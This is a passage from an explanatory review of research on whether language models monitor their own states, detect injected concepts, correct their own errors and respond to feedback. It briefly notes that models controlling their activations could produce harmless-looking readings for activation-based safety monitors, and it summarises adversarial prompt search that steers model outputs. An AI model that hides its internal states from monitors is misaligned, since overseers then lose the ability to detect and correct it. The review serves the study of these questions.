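A model can suppress a distracting word without monitoring itself, so researchers also measure whether it is less confident when it is wrong. In another CogBattery task, models and people answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the right one had the higher rating about 71% of the time for people and 57% for models. Ratings unrelated to correctness would score 50%.

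The models' output probabilities were more informative. In 41 models, Hou and colleagues read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly. These separated right from wrong answers 76% of the time, compared with 57% for the confidence ratings on the same questions. The models had a usable signal of likely error but mostly failed to express it. This gap between stated confidence and accuracy matters to users, who normally see only the words. (The nine largest models' ratings were closer to people's, though again with a wide interval.)

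A model may also have such a signal without using it, but Hou and colleagues cite another study in which some models did use confidence to decide when not to answer.

### Learning to report and shift activations

In human neurofeedback, a person watches a score computed from their brain activity, such as a fear response to pictures of spiders, and tries to change the score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

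The researchers first chose a direction in one layer's activations, which amounts to a weighted sum of them. They then ran sentences about moral and immoral acts through the model and labelled each sentence 0 if its sum was low or 1 if it was high. The model saw up to 256 labelled sentences, but no explanation of what the labels meant. It then had to do one of three things: predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would produce a given label, or shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence chosen for it.

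Models improved at these tasks as they saw more examples, without any change to their weights. They did best with the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They did fairly well with directions along which the activations varied a lot, but poorly with directions that had little variation. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity.

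The models' control over their activations was also weak and imprecise. They shifted their activations much less on a fixed sentence than when they could write their own. Activations usually moved further along a high-variation direction when the model was given examples for a different direction than when it was given examples for that one. But larger models had more control, and Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their normal range. This could be a problem for safety systems that read activations, because a model might learn to produce readings that look harmless.

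Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation of the label predictions. A model could work out from the examples that label 1 means "moral" and then classify each new sentence by its meaning, without monitoring its activations at all. They tested this in two ways:

- Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, predicted the labels for the high-variation directions at least as well as the models did.
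- When the researchers used randomly relabelled sentences to define a direction with no clear meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have got by always choosing the more common label.

This is strong evidence that the label predictions are not self-monitoring. It also explains why meaningful directions were the easiest to report. The shifts on fixed sentences are harder to explain as classification, but an instruction earlier in the prompt can change later activations without any monitoring.

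### Injecting a concept

Concept injection avoids this problem because the researcher changes the activations and leaves the input alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models from Anthropic, where Lindsey works. To find the pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the pattern to one layer's activations while the model read the question and answered.

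A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the word first could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. Injecting a concept did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

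The model still failed far more often than it succeeded. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made its answers incoherent.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the brain's forward model, which compares a sensation with a copy of the command. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended, so its judgement depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly. Both date from 2025, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

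### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on a Qwen model and a Llama model. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials. Both often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Detecting an injection and identifying its concept seem to be separate abilities.

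Singh and colleagues question whether these models detect injections at all. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, also reported many of these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third possible answer for manipulation through the prompt, the two models still could not reliably distinguish it from injection, and neither could Gemma-3-27B. The researchers conclude that the models' reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

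In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task more specific. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not take clues from its own earlier output. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the positions.

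| Model | Right position named after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The models scored below that when the researchers made random changes of the same size, so they were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance. However, these figures overstate the models' ability because the researchers kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models could also be unreliable when nothing had been injected. With one labelling scheme, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

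To trace how the report arises, Zou and colleagues then studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Thirty-two "gate" heads, 3% to 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another, the models named the position of the router outputs' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and that of the gate outputs' injection in 3% to 5%.

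A vague sense that something is odd would not be enough to locate an injection. But the experiment does not include Singh and colleagues' comparison with a misleading prompt, so it does not fully answer their objection. Part of the dispute is over what counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change, arises inside the model and does more than turn the change directly into words. Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents the state as its own. They point out that nobody would call it introspection if a simple rule printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large.

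Training can greatly improve models' ability to detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning let models detect up to 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and name 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training. However, such training could teach a model one specific skill without giving it a general ability to monitor itself.

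For reliability, the definition matters less than which faults a model can detect. A model's warning can be useful even if the model doesn't understand the fault. The bigger problem is that an injected concept is an artificial fault, and ordinary errors may not produce anything unusual for the model to detect. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that many language models state falsehoods with high certainty across many tasks. No experiment on injected concepts shows that a model would notice such falsehoods.

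### Stopping in the middle of an answer

A model might also notice a disturbance and recover from it without being prompted to look for one. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering their activations towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started a much better explanation of probability while the steering was still on.

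Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all steered answers, it restarted and its last attempt was better than its first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models each restarted and improved in less than 1% of steered answers. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. These counts exclude any unannounced recoveries.

Such a restart could happen because the model detects a fault in its own activations or because it reads its own text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of steered answers to the same model with steering off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matching steered runs, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of the restarts improved the answer. The visible text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made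 both restarts and successful repairs less common.

Staying on topic afterwards is a separate matter, because the steering continues to push the model away. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text from 447 cases and scored each for relevance:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
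| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery. The rest might come from the correction's wording, which could help more than ordinary on-topic text, or from some internal process that resists the steering. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce successful restarts. This suggests that some internal features contribute, but it does not identify a monitoring system.

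Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a larger effect. With this instruction, it restarted in 31.7% of answers and did so successfully in 14.8%. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise.

### How this compares with biological monitoring

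The evidence is strongest on whether models can hold back a distracting response. Many small open models do this badly, and some larger ones may do it about as well as people in text versions of the tasks. An accuracy score cannot show whether a model tightens its control after meeting a conflict, an adjustment that *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a signature of control in humans.

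Good evidence also shows that open models' output probabilities contain information about likely errors, although the models often don't report it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can sometimes detect a concept injected into their activations and check an unexpected word against their earlier activations, but they usually miss the injected concept. Llama-3.3-70B can sometimes return to its task while being steered away from it, mostly after processing its own mistaken output. None of these experiments shows a model reliably catching its own ordinary errors before the wrong response is complete, as people do with some slips.

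A better experiment would use the strongest models of late 2026 and errors they make without researchers inducing them. The tasks would need answers that researchers can check and be hard enough that the models sometimes fail. The model would have to give, revise or withhold each answer without outside feedback. Researchers would count the errors it stopped and the correct answers it withheld or made wrong.

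The researchers would then give the same questions and draft answers to a second copy of the model, which could read the text but not the first copy's activations. If both copies spotted errors equally well, the first would have shown no advantage from access to its own activations. If the first did better, the researchers would look for the internal signal responsible and switch it off. If the model then stopped fewer errors but did the task just as well, self-monitoring would be the best explanation. Trials with misleading prompts and injected concepts would show whether the signal responds specifically to errors or to anything unusual.

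Only the developers of closed models, or evaluators they give access to, could run the whole experiment. Outsiders could run the comparison between copies, which would at least show whether a model can judge its own answers better than another reader.

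## Do models correct their mistakes or build on them?

Most tests of self-monitoring cover single answers. In a long task, a model that misses a mistake has to continue from it, so even rare mistakes could add up to failure.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

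Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this argument against language models in slides for a talk at Harvard. If *e* is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. He still said so in September 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

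If a model repairs half of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. Repairing nine in ten would raise that chance to about 90%. But if the checking that repairs half the errors also spoils one correct step in 200, the chance drops back to 37%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many errors models detect and repair, and how many they introduce while trying.

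*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the formula but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. The third is true by LeCun's definition. If a model writes "Wednesday" and then "sorry, I meant Tuesday", the text can still end as a correct answer, so "Wednesday" never took it outside the set of correct answers. On this definition, *e* is smaller for a model that recovers well, and it can't be measured by counting the model's slips.

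### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

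The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of no mistakes so far fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it followed correctly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

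When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was itself a problem. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But even in the largest models, accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which for a text full of errors is with another error.

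They tried several remedies:

- **Longer reasoning.** Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, were equally accurate at turn 100 however many earlier answers were wrong. This shows that old errors did not cause new ones, not that the models repaired the old ones.
- **Self-checking.** Telling models to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the space for text and its accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.
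- **A shorter context.** Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably. This suits a running total, where the latest figure contains everything the model needs, but many tasks depend on details from much earlier.

Longer reasoning also let models do more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it corrected none of them, it made about one error per 10,000 steps.

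Similar effects appear outside arithmetic. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited the earlier parts of long answers and found that errors there made later statements less accurate, separately from the effect of length. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though these judgements are subjective.

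Longer reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers across 16 attempts at each of 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

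| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

Across four sets of competition problems, GPT-5 and the Gemini models never lost more than 7.5 percentage points of accuracy when shown a wrong draft. The open models often lost 10 to 20 points or more, and telling them that the draft was wrong did not eliminate these losses. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, whereas taking a majority vote among fresh attempts raised it.

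The two studies are compatible. In the running-total task, a thinking model can do the next addition without relying on how it did the earlier ones. A wrong draft is harder to ignore because it contains a complete line of reasoning for the problem the model is trying to solve.

### Where the simple formula fails

If errors lead to more errors, the formula is too optimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it is usually too pessimistic, because most tokens hardly matter. They estimate that only 5% to 10% are "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which depend on distant parts of the text. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. Their formula is

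*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*key)ᵏ (1 − *e*non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *k* is the number of key tokens, and *e*key and *e*non are the error rates for key tokens and all others. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a uniform error rate of 1% leaves almost no chance of a correct answer. If only 50 tokens are key, with the same 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong, the chance is about 61%.

Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute that errors are independent. Many errors change nothing, but after a serious one the model may keep writing fluent text consistent with it. They based their argument on other people's studies, and nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. Their argument is also less relevant to tasks like the running total, where every step matters.

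*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison. It cites a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a loop and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly linked to how full the model's context is. Independent compounding predicts a steady decline in the chance of success, but these runs mostly either go well or fail badly.

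In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Ordinary software did the arithmetic, but the model had to call it 196 times in the right order and carry four numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right (62%), whereas 99% accuracy per call would give 14%. Another 71 runs produced no code, some because the researchers stopped them during development. Counting those 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20%.

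Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight of the procedure's 64 rounds, so the errors were not independent. Success also fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, which shows that shortening the context can hurt performance. *LEAD* (2026) isolates the steps of a long task from one another but keeps enough nearby context for the model to correct errors.

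### From prompting to training

In 2023, several papers proposed that a model could improve an answer by criticising and rewriting it. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, another paper from that year, by Huang and colleagues, found that intrinsic self-correction did not reliably improve reasoning and could make it worse.

Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and code. Most methods raised average scores, but models already trained to reason at length gained little. The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but these call for caution because the starting score of 18.6% was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

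The same researchers tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected its wrong answers, and how often it made right ones wrong, on three difficult sets of questions. With an intrinsic method, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. With a method that looks up outside sources, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%.

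The formula for human review also applies to these figures. The intrinsic method reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 15.5% of the time, and the method with outside sources only if it is wrong more than about 8.7% of the time. With the same repair and spoiling rates, the intrinsic method would double a 5% error rate to about 10%, though the repair and spoiling rates would probably differ on easier questions.

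Asking a model to revise its answer repeatedly can introduce new errors. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), six models, most of them small, revised their answers up to five times. When the models wrote answers in their own words, the first one or two rounds fixed many errors, but later rounds increasingly turned right answers into wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the models changed few answers, right or wrong.

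Training has led some models to correct their mistakes without being prompted to. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own errors, which it cannot do while learning to predict text that people wrote. Kumar and colleagues used this method in 2024 to teach models to correct themselves, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 now outline a solution, find mistakes and revise them as they reason.

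In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs less computation on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The researchers inserted errors into a fifth of the worked training examples, following each error with a statement that a mistake had occurred and then the correct step.

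This training improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The models had learned to recognise inserted errors much better than natural ones. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a model trained on clean examples.

On multiplication, the program that inserted the errors could exactly reproduce more than 95% of a sample of the models' natural errors, so the result there probably isn't due to unrealistic errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues think the context in which a model makes an error is what matters, and that reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on its own mistakes. They compared only models trained on worked examples, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

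### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

A model can recognise an error without correcting it. On multiplication, the Qwen model recognised 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same mistake.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the first wrong step and producing a right answer. Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems, then retested each model on the problems it had got wrong.

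| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 57% | 82% | 10% |
| Repaired when asked to check | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Repaired using the model's own guess at the wrong step | 27% | 15% | 13% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 20% | 68% | 61% |

Claude repaired more errors than it detected, probably because solving a problem again can give the right answer even if the model has not noticed a mistake. Using the model's own guess about where the error was reduced repairs for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Li says this hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight.

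Li concludes that more accurate models make fewer but "deeper" errors. DeepSeek more often misunderstood the problem or reasoned badly, while most of GPT-3.5's errors were arithmetic slips, which are easier to fix. The evidence for this is limited because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek's 17% repair rate comes from only five repairs out of 30. Its true rate could be as high as GPT-3.5's. The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but the problems DeepSeek got wrong may have been harder.

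The idea is still plausible, and it matters for reliability because a checker that shares the misunderstanding behind an answer will tend to approve it. Despite its poor self-repair, the stronger model still had fewer errors overall. After three rounds, DeepSeek had 24 wrong answers out of 500, compared with 54 for GPT-3.5. These totals exclude any right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones, because Li retested only wrong answers.

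### Tests or self-correction?

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks have many steps that depend on earlier ones, so the prediction that errors must ruin long outputs was wrong, at least for software. But the agents could be succeeding because they make fewer errors, because they correct themselves better, or because they see error messages and test results as they work.

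The benefit of tests depends on their quality. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects, which hidden tests judge as solved or unsolved. They kept the agent that wrote the fixes the same and changed the tests it was given:

| Tests given to the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Written by another copy of the same Qwen model | 57.3% |
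| Written by GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |

Bad tests lead an agent to correct its work towards the wrong target. If a program fails only when a list is empty, a model that overlooks this case may write both a fix and a test that ignore it. The test then passes and the fault remains. The researchers trained one copy of the Qwen model to write tests and another to repair code. Together, the two solved 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without the tests. Some of this gain may come from the extra computing the tests required.

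*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents do not need to write many tests. It compared six models on the same 500 problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Telling four models to write more or fewer tests changed the number of problems they solved by at most 13 out of 500, which could be chance. But the agents could still run the code and the project's existing tests, so they always had external feedback.

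Models may also have learned some of their seemingly intrinsic skill at repairing code without running it from test results during training. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that developers widely use test results as the reward when they train coding agents, including Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5.

Nobody can yet say how much of the agents' success comes from each source. Chen, Wang and Qu found no controlled comparison that separates what the model contributes from what the software around it contributes. To make one for error correction, researchers could give the same agent the same long software tasks and the same computing budget under three conditions:

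| What the agent can do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Read and edit files, but run nothing | How many errors it repairs unaided |
| Also run its code and the project's existing tests | What ordinary external signals add |
| Also use extra tests that experts have checked | How far poor tests hold it back |

Researchers would use hidden tests to check the final result, but success rates alone would not be enough, because an agent that cannot run code might make more errors as well as repair fewer. They would also need to record whether the agent detected, located and repaired each wrong edit, and count the correct edits it spoiled. The errors should be the agent's own, since small models that recognised inserted errors often missed natural ones.

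If the agent repaired nearly as many errors without running anything, intrinsic self-correction would explain most of its repairs during use. To find out whether the agent learned that skill from tests, researchers would need to train a second model in the same way but without test results in its reward.

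## Can outside feedback bring a model to a chosen output?

When a user corrects a model's booking by typing "no, Tuesday", the model gets an outside signal that its answer is wrong, which it lacks when it corrects itself unaided. The signal helps only if some message from the user can lead to the right booking and the model moves towards that booking when it gets the message. Control theory has exact definitions of what inputs can achieve, and experiments on repeated revision have measured how well models act on corrections.

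### Reachable and controllable

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat a conversation as a control system. The starting point *x*₀ is the text that opens the conversation. In each turn, the user supplies an input from an allowed set *U*. After *t* turns, a fixed rule converts the model's latest output into a value *y*, such as its number of words. The reachable set is

*R*(*x*₀, *U*, *t*) = all values *y* that some sequence of *t* inputs from *U* produces, starting from *x*₀

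The system is controllable on a range of values if, for some *t*, every value in the range belongs to the reachable set of every starting point.

Suppose a chatbot can write replies of 1 to 10 words after "Hi", but only 4 to 10 words after a long, formal opening. A three-word reply is reachable from "Hi", but across both openings the chatbot is controllable only for replies of 4 to 10 words. Neither definition requires the input to be easy to find, so a value counts as reachable even if the only input that produces it is gibberish that no user would type.

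A single unusual starting point could make the controllable set empty, so Cheng and colleagues also define a weaker version. The *α*-controllable set contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − *α* of starting points, so at least 90% of them when *α* = 0.1.

### Two theories of prompting from 2023

In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues offered what they believed was the first formal definition of controllability for language models. Because almost every possible string of tokens is gibberish, they considered only "meaningful" sentences, which they defined as combinations of text fragments found on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it in a limited number of steps.

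They concluded that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings. A skilled adversary could therefore steer it anywhere in that space, although its designers could add safeguards to keep it away from certain regions. But the argument assumes much of what a user would want proved, because it postulates that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings one-to-one and that a user can run this mapping backwards to find a suitable prompt.

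In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful text and measured reachability directly. They took excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. They then used software to search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely continuation when placed before the excerpt.

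In Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that already had the highest probability under the model. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least likely, the search succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

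These percentages are minimums, because the search may have missed prompts that work. However, they concern one token at a time, and the search for longer prompts used gradients, which show how a model's output would change with its input. Ordinary users of closed models cannot see these gradients.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt of *k* tokens can do to a single self-attention layer, the kind that combines information from different positions in the text. The fixed text pulls the layer's output in some direction of its own, and the prompt has to cancel whatever part of that pull doesn't point towards the wanted output. No prompt of *k* tokens can work if, at any position,

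‖*Y*⊥‖ > *kγ*

where ‖*Y*⊥‖ is the size of the part to cancel and *γ* is a ceiling on how much each prompt token can contribute. If the size is 12 and *γ* is 2.5, four tokens can cancel at most 10, so a four-token prompt must fail. Five tokens might succeed, but the theorem doesn't promise it. Because the proof covers one layer and a real model has dozens, it gives no minimum prompt length for a whole model.

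### How GenCtrl estimates what is controllable

Bhargava and colleagues searched for the best input they could find. Cheng and colleagues instead sample inputs of the kind a user might send, and their method needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Choose a measure and divide its range into *N* bins, such as ten bands of a formality score.
2. From one starting point, run many conversations with randomly drawn inputs. The bins that the outputs fall into form the estimated reachable set.
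3. Do the same from many other starting points.
4. Intersect the results, keeping only the bins that appear in every estimated reachable set.

Two formulas give the number of conversations. For each starting point, it is

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the smallest probability worth detecting and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. The reasoning is short. If outputs fall into a bin with probability at least *p*, all *m* conversations miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *N* bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ, and the formula keeps that below *δ*. For ten bins, *p* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.0005, it gives 94 conversations.

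The number of starting points is

*k* ≥ log(*εδ*′) / log(1 − *α*)

where *ε* limits the total weight of bins that the final set wrongly includes, and *δ*′ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. If *α* is 0.1 and the other two are 0.05, the formula gives 57 starting points. The whole estimate then takes 94 × 57 = 5,358 conversations, and its guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9995⁵⁷, or about 92%.

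The guarantee protects against including bins that don't belong, but gives much less assurance about bins left out. An output that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 39% chance of never appearing in 94 of them, and almost no chance of appearing in all 57 sets. A missing bin may therefore be reachable with a rare or cleverly chosen input. Amo Alonso and Pavone call missing bins "provably" not reachable, a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

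Intersecting every set is also stricter than the definition. A bin that is reachable from 95% of starting points belongs in the 0.1-controllable set, but has only about a 5% chance of remaining after 57 intersections. Only bins that are reachable from every starting point are certain to remain, although Cheng and colleagues say that their method never leaves out a bin that belongs in the controllable set. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a looser rule, which keeps bins that appear in at least 90% of the sets.

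### Formality, word length and object counts

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for stories with a given formality between 0% and 100%. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score didn't match the request, the next message said whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. The conversations ran for five turns.

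Without worked examples in the first request, none of the models was controllable over the full range. Amo Alonso and Pavone report that Gemma covered barely half the range after five turns. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still did not. A single turn with examples gave Qwen and Gemma wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them, but feedback helped SmolLM3 more.

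Models often overshot even though the feedback contained the exact error. Asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen scored 99.72% on its first attempt. Its next three attempts scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, and the fifth repeated the second verbatim. A request for 25.65% went better, with scores of 12.27% on the first attempt and 25.24% on the second.

Covering a range is also easier than hitting a requested point in it. Qwen3-4B, the most accurate of the three when given examples, had a median tracking error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but the average error was still about 0.25 at 14 billion parameters, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The paper gives the length of this test as five turns in one place and one turn in another. Part of the error may come from the scale, since there is no agreed standard for a story that is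 25.65% formal, and a model without examples has to guess how the scoring network would rate its text.

Results on other tasks were hard to predict from these. With examples, Gemma was controllable on 61% of the range for average word length, compared with 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen. Yet only Qwen had perfect control when asked for an even or an odd number. SmolLM3 was highly accurate on that task on average, but it failed from too many starting points to count as controllable.

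Image models had similar trouble. Cheng and colleagues asked for images of 0 to 20 objects on a white background, covering 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, produced counts that correlated strongly with the requested number, but its median error was 3.52 objects. When asked for a certain colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range, but the request had almost no influence on the result, and the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1.

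### When the feedback is exact

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only requirements that a simple program can check, such as a word count. Unlike a formality score, which is debatable, this feedback was exact, so any failure came from how the model acted on it.

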